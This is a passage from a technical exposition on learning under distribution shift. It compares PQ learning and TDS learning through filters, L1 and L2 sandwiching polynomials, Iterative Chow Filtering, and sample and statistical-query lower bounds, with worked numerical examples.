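Each round removes a fraction of the test points at least R times the fraction of training points it removes, as in the version of Rejectron for noisy labels. All the rounds together therefore reject at most a fraction 1/R = η of the training points. Step 1 rejects a small additional fraction, and the proof shows that the total stays within the limit.

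The loss is even smaller if the two distributions are close. Let r be the share of training points that the filter rejects after step 1, and let d be the total variation distance between the distributions. The filter rejects at most a share r + d of the test points, so r is at most (r + d)/R. For R = 100 and d = 0.1, r is at most about 0.1%.

The filter also has to work on points it has never seen, and it might not if its list of stored cutoffs grew with the sample. Goel and colleagues therefore bound the number of rounds independently of the sample size. They sum the mean squares of a full set of uncorrelated scaled polynomials and show that each round lowers this sum by a fraction of order 1/dᵏ. The sum starts below a known limit, and the filter continues only while the sum stays above another, so the number of rounds is about dᵏ, up to factors of k and logarithms.

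### The filter on a line

Suppose the training points are standard Gaussian on the line and all have label 0. In the test set, 90% of the points are ordinary and 10% are foreign points at x = 5. Let η = 0.05, so R = 20, and use polynomials of degree at most 2. (In one dimension, a learner could simply abstain beyond its largest training point. The example only shows the filter's arithmetic.)

The functions 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2 each have mean square 1 on the training distribution, and the mean product of any two is 0. A combination of them is correctly scaled if the squares of its three coefficients add up to 1. At x = 5, the squares of the functions are 1, 25 and 288, which add up to 314. The scaled polynomial that is largest at 5 is

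p(x) = (12x² + 5x − 11)/√314,

and p(5)² = 314. It also has the largest mean square on the test set, because every scaled polynomial has the same mean square on the ordinary points. That mean is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 314 = 32.3. It exceeds 20, so the filter has to remove something.

Let q be the share of training points above a cutoff t. As long as t is below 314, the share of test points above it is 0.1 + 0.9q. The filter needs

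0.1 + 0.9q ≥ 20q, so q ≤ 0.1/19.1, or about 0.52%.

The lowest cutoff that achieves this is t ≈ 23.5, and p(x)² exceeds it when x > 2.64 or x < −3.06. The first round removes all the foreign points and 0.52% of the ordinary ones, about a tenth of the permitted 5%. The filter then stops because only ordinary points remain and no scaled polynomial has a mean square above 0.9.

If only 1% of the test points were at 5, the largest mean square would be 0.99 + 3.14 = 4.13, and the filter would remove nothing. A constant prediction of 0 would then be wrong on that 1% if the halfspace's threshold is below 5. With degree 2, up to 6% of the test points can be at 5 without triggering the filter. A higher degree reduces the error by lowering this limit, to 0.8% for degree 3 and 0.16% for degree 4.

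The filter also accepts test points after a harmless shift. Suppose all the test points come from a Gaussian with mean 1 instead of 0. Moment matching rejects this set because its first moment doesn't match. But the mean squares of the three functions are 1, 2 and 3.5, and no scaled polynomial can have a mean square above their sum of 6.5, so the filter accepts every point. If the threshold is at 5, only 0.003% of the points have label 1.

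### The price of the weaker condition

In d dimensions, the PQ learner copies the TDS learner except when one label is very rare. It then predicts the common label and uses the filter as its selector. Since (w · x)ᵏ is itself a polynomial of degree k, the filter limits the mean of its square. With the constants of Goel and colleagues and both error and rejection rate set to ε,

Pr[w · x ≥ τ and g(x) = 1] ≤ (400/ε) · (1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ (2k − 1)) / τ²ᵏ.

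The factor 400/ε is new because the filter allows the mean to be much larger than its Gaussian value, while moment matching keeps it close. The rest of the bound shrinks exponentially in k when τ² is a large enough multiple of k, so multiplying k by a constant offsets the 400/ε. The running time is therefore still d^O(log(1/ε)).

The constant in the exponent matters in practice. With ε = 0.01 and the idealised filter at R = 100, a limit on the mean of (w · x)⁸ works only for offsets of 5.7 or more, compared with 3.2 for moment matching. Using (w · x)¹⁶ lowers the minimum offset to 4.4, where one training point in 190,000 has label 1. For d = 100, this higher power requires computing the leading eigenvector of a matrix with 350 billion rows, so the two tasks match only in the form of the bound.

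### What makes the conversion possible

Both constructions replace a test of the whole set with a filter that removes the points that make the test fail. These are the points in the disagreement region for homogeneous halfspaces, and the points where the polynomial that failed the test is largest for strongly biased halfspaces.

The responsible points are easy to find because each test sums one number per test point, either a count of 0 or 1 or p(x)². A TDS learner's decision to accept or reject need not be based on such a sum, so TDSBoost, the general reduction, needs the hybrid argument to sort individual points.

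The filter also avoids the obstacle that stops TDSBoost from working with a fixed training distribution. It removes only test points and always compares the rest with the full Gaussian distribution. An arbitrary TDS learner could reject the remaining set just because some kinds of point are missing, but the filter's condition has no lower limit that missing points could violate.

The matching running times therefore depend on the particular tests that these TDS learners use. They are also only upper bounds, so they don't prove that the two tasks are equally hard. A polynomial-time TDS learner for general halfspaces with Gaussian training data would yield a polynomial-time PQ learner only if its test could also be broken down into contributions from individual points, or if someone found a reduction that works for a fixed training distribution.

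## For richer classes, does rejecting points need stronger tools?

Between June 2024 and May 2026, rejecting points seemed to need stronger tools. For classes richer than halfspaces, researchers approximate the unknown rule with polynomials, and the general PQ algorithm needed a stronger kind of approximation than the general TDS algorithm. As a result, for DNF formulas with uniform training data, the best PQ exponent was exponentially larger than the TDS exponent. In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that the weaker approximation is enough for PQ learning too.

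### A polynomial above and a polynomial below

The TDS learner for strongly biased halfspaces used the fact that (w · x)ᵏ/τᵏ, for even k, is never negative and is at least 1 wherever w · x ≥ τ. A halfspace with offset τ therefore lies between 0 and this polynomial at every point. In general, two polynomials *sandwich* a rule f if

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x.

We call the difference p_up − p_down the *gap*. *L1 sandwiching* requires the gap to have a small mean over the training distribution, and *L2 sandwiching* requires the squared gap to have a small mean. The algorithms below take about d^O(ℓ) time, where ℓ is the degree of the polynomials, so the degree matters most for speed.

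Learning without shift needs only a polynomial that is close to f on average over the training distribution. Under distribution shift, all the test points may lie where that polynomial is far from f. Sandwiching polynomials are more useful because they bound f from below and above at every point. The gap between them is also a polynomial, so its mean depends only on moments, which a learner can estimate from unlabelled test points. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) shows that if two distributions have nearly the same low-degree moments, polynomials that sandwich a rule to within ε under one distribution do so to within 2ε under the other.

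Some rules have very simple sandwiches. For an AND of many uniformly random bits, 0 is a lower bound and the product of any ℓ of the bits is an upper bound. The gap between these bounds is 1 with probability 2^(−ℓ) and 0 otherwise, so degree 7 is enough to bring its mean and mean square below 1%, no matter how many bits the AND has.

A DNF formula is an OR of such conjunctions. If we add up their upper polynomials, we count a point once for every conjunction that it satisfies. Take the rule that 12 particular bits are all 1 and at least one of 100 other bits is 1. As a DNF formula, it has 100 terms with 13 bits each. The sum of the terms lies above the rule, and 0 lies below it. The gap is nonzero for only about one point in 4,096, but there it is about 50. Its mean is 1.2%, while its mean square is 62%. (This particular rule has a better sandwich, with the product of the 12 bits on top.)

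L2 sandwiching is stronger than L1 sandwiching because rare points with a large gap hardly affect the mean but can dominate the mean square. The mean gap is at most the square root of the mean square gap, so a small mean square always implies a small mean. But the mean square of a polynomial of degree ℓ can be up to Cᶩ times the square of its mean absolute value, where C is a constant that depends on the training distribution. An L1 sandwich is therefore guaranteed to be an L2 sandwich only if its mean gap is exponentially small in ℓ. For DNF formulas of size s, the known degree for a mean gap of γ is K · log(1/γ), where K is a power of log s. A gap exponentially small in ℓ would require a degree of order Kℓ, which is more than ℓ, so this conversion never succeeds.

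L1 sandwiching is also better understood, because it comes from research on pseudorandomness, which studies when a distribution with little true randomness can replace the uniform one. By convex duality, a rule has a good L1 sandwich of degree ℓ exactly when every distribution that matches the uniform moments up to degree ℓ gives label 1 nearly the same probability as the uniform distribution does. Mark Braverman proved that constant-depth circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, have this property with ℓ equal to a power of log s. DNF formulas are the two-layer case. Duality does not produce L2 sandwiches, so Klivans and colleagues had to construct theirs explicitly.

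### How a TDS learner uses a sandwich

In the first paper on TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues proved that L2 sandwiching is enough. Their learner rejects the test set if its moments differ noticeably from those of the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p of degree ℓ to the training labels by least squares and predicts 1 wherever p(x) is at least ½.

If a prediction is wrong, p(x) is at least ½ away from f(x), so the test error is at most four times the mean of (p − f)². The learner can't estimate this mean from moments, because f is not a polynomial. But f lies between p_down and p_up, so

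(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

Both squares on the right are polynomials of degree at most 2ℓ. If the moments match up to that degree, the squares have nearly the same means on the test and training data. On the training data, the second mean is small because of L2 sandwiching, and the first is small because p and p_down are both close to f. The learner never has to find p_down or p_up, which appear only in the proof.

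The argument fails with absolute values in place of squares, because the absolute value of a polynomial is generally not a polynomial. For example, a variable that equals −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same first three moments as a standard Gaussian, but the mean of |x| is 1 for that variable and about 0.8 for the Gaussian.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, got around this and proved that L1 sandwiching is enough for TDS learning. Their learner first trains a hypothesis h by any method. It then compares the moments of the test and training data, and the *Chow parameters* of h on each. A Chow parameter is the mean of the product of h(x) and up to ℓ coordinates of x. The halfspace learners that averaged points multiplied by their labels were estimating Chow parameters of degree 1. This learner can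 also compute the Chow parameters of h on the test data, because they depend on its own predictions, not the true labels.

For a fixed h, the disagreement between h and f is a linear function of f. It equals f(x) where h(x) = 0, and 1 − f(x) where h(x) = 1. Replacing f with p_up in the first case and p_down in the second gives an upper bound whose mean is a combination of moments and Chow parameters. If these match between the training and test data, the mean of the bound is nearly the same on both. So h and f disagree on test points at most about γ more often than on training points, where γ is the mean of the gap between p_up and p_down, not of its square.

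The conclusion holds for every rule in the class at once. The noisy TDS learner with error λ + opt + ε accepts only if no rule disagrees with h much more often on test data than on training data. Comparing Chow parameters is an efficient way to check this.

### Why the first general PQ learner needed L2 sandwiching

Also in June 2024, Goel and colleagues turned the least-squares method into a PQ learner. Their spectral filter removes test points until, for every polynomial q of degree at most ℓ, the mean of q² over the accepted test points is at most of order 1/η times its training mean. (Here and below, means over accepted test points count rejected points as zero.) Both terms in the least-squares bound are squares of polynomials, so the filter limits both. For an error of ε, the mean square of the gap must then be of order εη.

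A filter for squares limits the mean of the gap on the accepted points only indirectly, by limiting the mean square. This works only if the training mean square was already small, which again requires L2 sandwiching.

*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, February 2026) still described it as an open question whether L1 sandwiching could support PQ learning. Its results made the question less pressing for geometric classes. For rules that depend on k halfspaces, with Gaussian training data and a fixed accuracy, it found L2 sandwiches of degree about k⁵, where the earlier bound was exponential in k. The proof replaces the rule's jump at the boundary with a steep slope, which polynomials can approximate well. The gap between the upper and lower polynomials stays small on average because few Gaussian points lie near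 the boundary. But the degree grows with the number of directions on which the rule depends, and a DNF formula may depend on all d bits.

### Why a filter cannot match Chow parameters

Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that removing test points cannot always make the moments and Chow parameters of the rest match the training data, which rules out the obvious way to get a PQ learner from L1 sandwiching in general. They use the earlier example, with training points uniform on [−1, 1] and test points uniform on [0, 1]. Let h(x) = 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so the training mean of h is ½. A selector that rejects at most 1% of the training points must accept at least 98% of the test points, so the mean of h over the accepted test points is at least 0.98.

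So they replace equality with an upper limit. For some R > 1, and for every polynomial p of degree at most ℓ that is nowhere negative, they require

mean of h · p over accepted test points ≤ R · (mean of h · p in training),

and the same with 1 − h in place of h. The example satisfies this condition with R = 2 even if the selector accepts every point. Each point in [0, 1] is twice as likely in testing as in training, and 1 − h is zero there.

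### From the condition to a bound on the error

Suppose that the condition holds and that p_down and p_up sandwich f with mean gap γ. An accepted prediction is wrong if h = 1 and f = 0, or if h = 0 and f = 1. Taking means over the accepted test points,

Pr[h ≠ f and g = 1] = mean of h(1 − f) + mean of (1 − h)f
≤ mean of h(1 − p_down) + mean of (1 − h)p_up.

Since f is always 0 or 1, we have 1 − p_down ≥ 1 − f ≥ 0 and p_up ≥ f ≥ 0. Both polynomials are therefore nonnegative, so the condition applies to them and bounds the last line by R times the value of the same expression in training.

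We can now put f back in. On the training distribution, 1 − p_down exceeds 1 − f by at most the gap, and p_up exceeds f by at most the gap. At each point, only one of h and 1 − h is nonzero, so the gap counts once:

Pr[h ≠ f and g = 1] ≤ R · (Pr[h ≠ f] in training + γ).

For example, with R = 20 and a target error of 1%, the training error of h and the mean gap can total at most 0.05%. With noisy labels, the same inequality gives the earlier bound in terms of λ_train and λ_test.

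The proof needs the weights h and 1 − h. Suppose every true label is 0, the training points are uniform on the corners of a 100-dimensional cube, and h wrongly predicts 1 on a random 1% of the corners. All the test points lie in that 1%. This set contains about 10²⁸ scattered corners, so its low-degree moments are practically the same as those of the whole cube. A filter that used only polynomials in x would therefore remove nothing, and h would be wrong on every test point. With the weight h, the condition for R = 20 fails even for the constant polynomial p = 1, because the mean of h is 1 in testing and 0.01 in training. Removing every point where h(x) = 1 fixes this and removes only 1% of the training distribution.

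### The filtering loop

*Iterative Chow Filtering* enforces the condition by removing test points. Let u stand for either h or 1 − h. The algorithm considers only scaled polynomials, for which the training mean of u(x)|p(x)| is at most about ε/R and the training mean of p(x)² is below a fixed limit. It works as follows:

1. Remove test points at which u(x)|p(x)| is enormous for some u and some scaled polynomial p.
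2. Find the u and the scaled p for which u(x)p(x) has the largest mean over the remaining test points, still dividing by the original number of points.
3. If this mean is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise find the lowest cutoff t such that the remaining test points with u(x)|p(x)| > t make up slightly more than R times as large a share of the test sample as such points do of the training sample. Remove them, store u, p and t, and return to step 2.

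As with the spectral filter, the selector applies step 1 and all the stored cutoffs to new points.

When the loop stops, every scaled polynomial has a test mean of at most ε, which is R times the largest training mean that the scaling allows. Up to a small additive error, this is the condition the proof needs. Because it is hard to check that a polynomial in many variables is nonnegative, the search in step 2 doesn't require this of p. It uses |p| on the training side instead, which makes no difference for the polynomials in the proof.

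The same arguments as for the spectral filter show that a suitable cutoff exists and that the selector rejects at most about 1/R of the training distribution. Setting R = 1/η therefore gives the required rejection rate. The number of rounds is easier to bound here because each round removes at least a fixed share of the test sample.

Step 2 is still a convex optimisation problem with about dᶩ unknown coefficients, though no longer an eigenvector calculation. Because of step 1, applying the selector to a new point requires solving another such problem.

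The scaling still limits the mean of p(x)², and for p_up this mean may be as large as Cᶩ. But it affects only the number of samples and the running time, which are of order d^O(ℓ) anyway, whereas in the method of Goel and colleagues the mean square of the gap enters the error bound.

The complete PQ learner fits a polynomial to the training labels by minimizing mean absolute error, then thresholds it to get h. It runs the filter with R ≈ 1/η and outputs h and the selector. The training distribution must satisfy the bound that relates mean squares to means. Uniform distributions on the cube satisfy it, as do all log-concave distributions, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian.

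### Running times

The table compares the resulting PQ learner with earlier ones when the permitted error and rejection rate are fixed. A polynomial threshold function labels a point by the sign of a polynomial, so halfspaces are the degree-1 case.

| Concept class | Training distribution | Iterative Chow Filtering | Earlier PQ learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform on the cube | d^O(log² s) | d^Õ(√s) |
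| Circuits of size s and depth t | uniform on the cube | d^((log s)^O(t)) | d^(√s · (log s)^O(t)), for formulas only |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | uniform on the cube | polynomial in d | 2^O(d) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree | Gaussian | polynomial in d | exponential in a power of d |
| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave | polynomial in d | none |

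For a DNF formula with d² terms, √s equals d, so the earlier bound was no better than going through all 2ᵈ corners of the cube. The new running time is d^O(log² d), which is *quasipolynomial* and close to what ordinary learning without shift achieves. The gain is less clear for smaller formulas. If we ignore constants and the factors hidden by the tilde, the exponents √s and (log₂ s)² are equal at s = 65,536. At a billion terms, √s is about 31,600 and (log₂ s)² is about 890.

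Besides the change from L2 to L1, the result in the last row needed a proof that does not require a bound on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials. Goel and colleagues require such a bound, and none is known for several halfspaces under log-concave distributions.

A bound that is polynomial in d can still have a very large exponent. For degree-3 threshold functions with Gaussian data, the known sandwiching degree for a mean gap of γ is of order (1/γ)^4116.

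The known degree is also still higher for PQ learning than for TDS learning, because PQ learning needs a mean gap γ of order εη, while a gap of order ε is enough for TDS learning. For circuits, the degree is proportional to log(1/γ), so it only doubles when ε = η. For degree-2 threshold functions on the cube, it grows like (1/γ)⁹. With ε = η = 0.1, the degree is then 10⁹ for TDS learning and 10¹⁸ for PQ learning, ignoring constants.

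The extra factor comes from setting R = 1/η. A TDS learner can run the same filter with R close to 1 and reject the test set if the filter removes too many test points. If the total variation distance between the distributions is θ, the filter removes at most about θ/(R − 1) of the training distribution, so it removes few points when the shift is small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this to obtain a tolerant TDS learner that needs a mean gap of only ε/64 and has error at most λ + opt + 4√θ + ε, where opt is the smallest training error in the class. The Chow test of 2024 is not tolerant, because it rejects whenever a single parameter is noticeably off.

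For noise-free labels, other methods can be much faster than sandwiching. The parity of all d bits has no useful sandwich of degree below d, because it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree, but a PQ learner can handle parities in polynomial time by adding up training points. For halfspaces with Gaussian data, Klivans and colleagues point out that matching moments alone would take time d^Ω̃(1/ε²), while their specialised algorithm takes d^O(log(1/ε)). However, the sandwiching methods also work when the labels are noisy.

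### The lesson of constant-depth circuits

Klivans and colleagues end their 2026 equivalence paper by asking whether PQ and TDS learning are also equivalent for a fixed training distribution. They give the example of constant-depth circuits with uniform training data, which had an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner, and add that nobody had proved a separation. Iterative Chow Filtering gave a quasipolynomial PQ learner for these circuits in the same month. Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan co-wrote both papers.

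This PQ learner cannot be obtained from the equivalence theorem, which requires a TDS learner that works for every training distribution. Like the one for halfspaces, it was built from the details of a particular TDS test. The Chow test compares averages over the test points, so a filter can find and remove the points that make an average too large.

The new algorithm also needed no new facts about circuits, since the L1 sandwiches it uses had been known since Braverman's work in 2009. For almost two years, PQ learning of circuits had looked exponentially harder than TDS learning only because the available proof squared the gap between the sandwiching polynomials.

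## Has either task been proved strictly easier than the other?

Nobody has proved that either task takes less time or fewer samples than the other. PQ learning can't be much easier, because every PQ learner yields a TDS learner, even for a fixed training distribution. TDSBoost gives the converse for arbitrary training distributions. TDS learning could still be strictly easier for some fixed training distribution, such as the Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues left this question open in their equivalence paper of May 2026. Stavropoulos proved new lower bounds for TDS learning in November 2026, but they do not separate it from PQ learning.

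TDS learning has one proven advantage in accuracy over PQ learning. Of the two, only a TDS learner can keep its error proportional to λ when labels are noisy.

### What a separation would require

A separation requires a concept class and a training distribution with an efficient TDS learner but provably no efficient PQ learner. Most of the usual proofs that PQ learning is hard don't give a separation. If the proof shows that ordinary learning is hard for the class, TDS learning is hard too, because a TDS learner must accept and learn when there is no shift.

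The proof therefore has to use test distributions that the TDS learner rejects. If the learner usually accepts a test distribution, its hypothesis already solves the PQ problem, with a selector that accepts every point. If it rejects, the hybrid argument yields a weak distinguisher between the training and test distributions. This step works even if the learner handles only Gaussian training data, and the difficulty begins when TDSBoost repeats it on truncated data. A hard test distribution must therefore differ from the training distribution in a way that an efficient algorithm can detect but can't exploit well enough to build a selector. This excludes an otherwise natural source of hard examples, test distributions that no efficient algorithm can tell from the training distribution.

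An unconditional proof of a separation in running time is out of reach for most classes. If P equalled NP, Rejectron could find its best-fitting rules in polynomial time, so PQ learning would be easy for every class with a polynomial VC dimension whose rules have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate. A separation in running time for such a class would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. A more realistic result would depend on an unproved assumption, cover only a restricted kind of algorithm, or concern the number of samples for a class with a huge VC dimension.

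### Monotone rules and convex sets

The known lower bounds on the number of samples apply to both tasks. For monotone rules with uniform training data on the d-dimensional cube, the first paper on TDS learning, by Klivans and colleagues, shows that more than 2^(0.04d) training or test points are needed. Without distribution shift, learning these rules takes time 2^Õ(√d), even from noisy labels.

The proof picks a random set S of 2^(0.1d) corners and compares two cases:

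- **No shift:** every label is 0, and the test points are uniform on the whole cube.
- **Shift:** the rule gives label 1 to every corner in S and to every corner above one of them, meaning one that we can reach by switching coordinates from −1 to 1. The test points are uniform on S, so they all have label 1.

The learner must accept and predict 0 almost everywhere if there is no shift, and must reject or predict 1 on most of S if there is. But with N = 2^(0.04d) points of each kind, it can hardly ever tell the two cases apart, because draws from S look like draws from the cube unless some member of S is drawn twice. The probability of that is at most N²/2^(0.1d) = 2^(−0.02d).

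The training labels don't help either. A random training point lies above a given random corner with probability (¾)ᵈ, since each coordinate must avoid one of four equally likely combinations. Summing over all N training points and all 2^(0.1d) corners bounds the probability that any training label is 1 by 2^(0.14d) · (¾)ᵈ, or about 2^(−0.275d). For d = 1,000, a learner with a trillion points of each kind would detect a difference about once in a million attempts.

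An ordinary learner can avoid this difficulty by predicting 0 everywhere. This is almost perfect when the test points are uniform, because the rule gives label 1 to a negligible share of the cube.

The same construction works directly for a PQ learner, and this allows larger errors than first converting it to a TDS learner. For example, let ε, η and δ all be 0.1. Without shift, the learner must accept and predict 0 on at least 80% of the cube with probability at least 90%, so it does this on at least 72% of the cube on average. With shift, it gets the same data, so it accepts and predicts 0 on nearly as much of S on average. All these predictions are wrong, but its guarantee allows an average error of at most 19%.

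For convex sets, the training points are Gaussian and the rule gives label 1 inside an unknown convex set. In high dimensions, at least 99% of Gaussian points lie in a thin shell around a ball. The proof starts with this ball and adds a random set S of points in the shell, plus whatever else is needed to make the set convex. If the points are far enough apart, each adds only a narrow spike to the ball, and the spikes do not meet outside it. For d = 10,000, a distance of about 61 is enough, and random points are typically 141 apart. The spikes therefore miss the training points in the shell, which all have label 0, while the test points at the tips have label 1. The lower bound is again 2^(0.04d), compared with 2^Õ(√d) for ordinary learning.

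Stavropoulos shows more generally how many samples TDS learning takes under the stricter requirement based on multiaccuracy. Up to polynomial factors, this number depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its rules can fit coin-flip labels on m random training points. It is 1 if every sequence of flips has a rule that fits it, and close to 0 if no rule does much better than chance. The lower bound assumes that the class contains the opposite of each of its rules and a constant rule.

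Monotone rules have a high Rademacher complexity. Among far fewer than 2^(0.2d) random corners of the d-dimensional cube, usually none lies above another, so whatever labels the corners get, some monotone rule fits them. The number of samples must therefore be exponential in d.

Stavropoulos gives no such characterisation for PQ learning. If someone found a class with low Rademacher complexity for which PQ learning still takes exponentially many samples, that would separate the two tasks without relying on any unproved assumption.

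### Lower bounds for statistical queries

A *statistical-query* (SQ) algorithm can access data only by asking for averages of functions with values between −1 and 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to some tolerance. Estimating an average to within a tolerance t takes on the order of 1/t² points, so a tiny tolerance corresponds to a large sample. Moment matching and gradient descent fit this model, but learning parities by Gaussian elimination does not. An SQ lower bound therefore rules out many standard methods, but not every algorithm.

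Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, proved the first such bounds for TDS learning, with Gaussian training data and noise-free labels:

- For a single halfspace, no SQ algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless both labels have training probability at least ε.
- For an intersection of two halfspaces with arbitrary offsets, SQ algorithms take time d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)), even if both labels are that common.

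The proof hides the shift in one random direction v in d dimensions. Along v, the test points follow a distribution whose first k moments equal those of a standard Gaussian, and in every perpendicular direction they are Gaussian. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* contains a lemma showing that, to distinguish these points from Gaussian ones, an SQ algorithm needs either a tolerance of at most k^(10k) · d^(−0.1k) or a number of queries exponential in some power of d. This tolerance is below 1 only if d exceeds k¹⁰⁰, so the constants matter only for the rate of growth.

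Such a distribution can put more than a fraction ε of the test points far out along v, where Gaussian points almost never lie. Suppose a halfspace gives label 1 only to that distant region. The training labels are then all 0, and a learner that accepts and predicts 0 has an error above ε. The learner must accept Gaussian test sets, so it can't simply reject every test set and has to detect the hidden direction. With two halfspaces, the first can split the training points evenly, which makes both labels common, while the second still cuts off only a distant region.

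These bounds also hold for PQ learning, because turning a PQ learner into a TDS learner only requires estimating one more average, the abstention rate. For single halfspaces, Stavropoulos gives an SQ lower bound of d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)) for TDS learning when d is at most polynomial in 1/ε. The known PQ learner takes time d^O(log(1/ε)), so in this range no TDS learner based on statistical queries can be much faster.

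With noisy labels, the known upper and lower bounds are much further apart. The best known TDS learner for general halfspaces takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), and under the standard definition the only known lower bound is the one for noise-free labels. Stavropoulos proves a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for SQ algorithms that meet the stricter requirement. SQ algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε′²) for agnostic learning with excess error ε′, and his reduction from agnostic learning has ε′ of order √ε, so the exponent becomes 1/ε. The bound does not carry over to PQ learners, which don't have to meet this requirement. A lower bound for TDS learning alone also can't show that TDS learning is the easier task.

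### Where TDS learners are still ahead

The table compares the best guarantees in the papers discussed so far. The first four rows are for Gaussian training data. A *missing filter* means that the TDS learner's test looks like it could be converted into a selector, but none of these papers does the conversion.

| Problem | TDS learning | PQ learning | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
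| General halfspaces, noisy labels | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/(εη)²), which is d^Õ(1/ε⁴) if η = ε | unclear |
| Homogeneous halfspaces, noisy labels | polynomial in d and 1/ε | same as above | missing filter |
| Intersections of k homogeneous halfspaces, noise-free, both labels common | 2^((k/ε)^O(1)) · poly(d) | d^((k/ε)^O(1)) if η = ε | missing filter |
| Homogeneous halfspaces, many test distributions at once | one learner accepts them all | no such guarantee | different definitions |
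| Neural networks | efficient learners for some cases | none | unclear |

For general halfspaces with noisy labels, the two running times differ because PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials with a mean gap of order εη, while TDS learning needs a gap of order ε. The known degree for a mean gap of γ is Õ(1/γ²). With ε = η = 0.1 and logarithmic factors ignored, the exponent in the running time is 100 for TDS learning and 10,000 for PQ learning. If η stays fixed as ε shrinks, both exponents grow at the same rate.

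Moving from L2 to L1 sandwiching did not reduce this exponent. The L2 bound in the first paper on TDS learning also has degree Õ(1/γ²), where γ is now the mean square gap, so the earlier PQ method had the same exponent up to logarithmic factors. For halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved the error guarantee instead.

Some PQ problems force an error of order λ/η, so part of the loss for noisy halfspaces may be unavoidable. This bound limits accuracy, but nobody has shown that it requires a larger exponent.

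### Three gaps that a filter might close

For homogeneous halfspaces with noisy labels, the TDS learner of Klivans and colleagues first finds a direction ŵ within an angle θ of the best one, where θ is of order λ + ε. It then has to check that no halfspace within this angle disagrees with ŵ on much more than a fraction θ of the test points. It can do this by cutting the space into thin slabs parallel to the learned hyperplane. Slab i contains the points with |ŵ · x| between iθ and (i + 1)θ.

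If a halfspace is within angle θ of ŵ, there is a unit vector u perpendicular to ŵ such that the two can disagree in slab i only where |u · x| is at least about i. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of all points that lie in slab i and on which they disagree is therefore at most 1/i² times the mean of (u · x)², where points outside the slab count as zero. For Gaussian points this mean is at most 0.8θ. Using 0.8θ for slab 0 as well, the total over all slabs is at most about 2.1θ.

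The check therefore needs only upper limits on mean squares. Goel and colleagues' spectral filter enforces such limits by removing test points, so it should work slab by slab. The limits would be about 1/η times as large, and the error would be of order λ/η + ε/η. Running the learner with a smaller ε would reduce the second term, and the first term already has the best order that general PQ learners can achieve.

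The same TDS learner can also accept every test distribution that is log-concave with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. This guarantee is stronger than completeness, and PQ learning has no counterpart. For example, the uniform distribution on the 100-dimensional cube [−√3, √3]^100 has these properties, but only about one Gaussian point in 6,000 falls inside the cube. A PQ learner with η = 0.01 may therefore abstain on the entire test distribution. To rule this out, the definition of PQ learning would have to limit rejections on every distribution in the family. A slab filter could probably meet such a limit, because it removes nothing when all the mean squares are small enough.

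For intersections of k homogeneous halfspaces, the TDS learner is faster because the true rule depends on only k directions. Klivans and colleagues reduce the dimension, then cover the remaining possibilities with a finite list of candidate rules and check how often each candidate disagrees with the hypothesis on test points. Rejectron makes the same check but has to search the whole class. A selector could abstain where suspicious candidates disagree with the hypothesis, and in the narrow regions where a candidate may differ from the rules it represents. The conversion would still have to keep those regions small under the training distribution.

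The gap is harder to judge for neural networks. Klivans and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, among the extensions of TDS learning. A network often outputs a number instead of one of two labels, so PQ learning would first need an accuracy condition that measures the size of errors.

### How far filtering can go

Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that suitable filters have often extended TDS results to PQ learning, most recently for constant-depth circuits. A general reason to expect this is that a filter never makes a hypothesis less safe. A hypothesis is safe if every rule that nearly agrees with it in training disagrees with it on few accepted test points, and removing test points cannot add disagreements. The filter only has to avoid rejecting too much of the training distribution.

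Any TDS learner based on statistical queries also provides a starting point for a filter. If every average it queries on the test distribution were within the tolerance of its training value, the learner could get the same answers as when there is no shift, and it would have to accept. So when it must reject a test distribution, at least one average differs from its training value by more than the tolerance. The function being averaged is then a weak distinguisher, and no hybrid argument is needed.

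But the average may be too low because the test set is missing some kinds of point, which a filter can't add. The successful filters avoid this problem because they require only upper limits. A separation might therefore come from a class where every efficient way to certify a hypothesis also requires lower limits, but no such class is known.

The successful conversions of TDS learners into PQ learners are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of those TDS learners use the same few methods, chiefly moments, Chow parameters and disagreement regions. Trying to convert a TDS learner built on a different principle would better test whether PQ learning can always match TDS learning.
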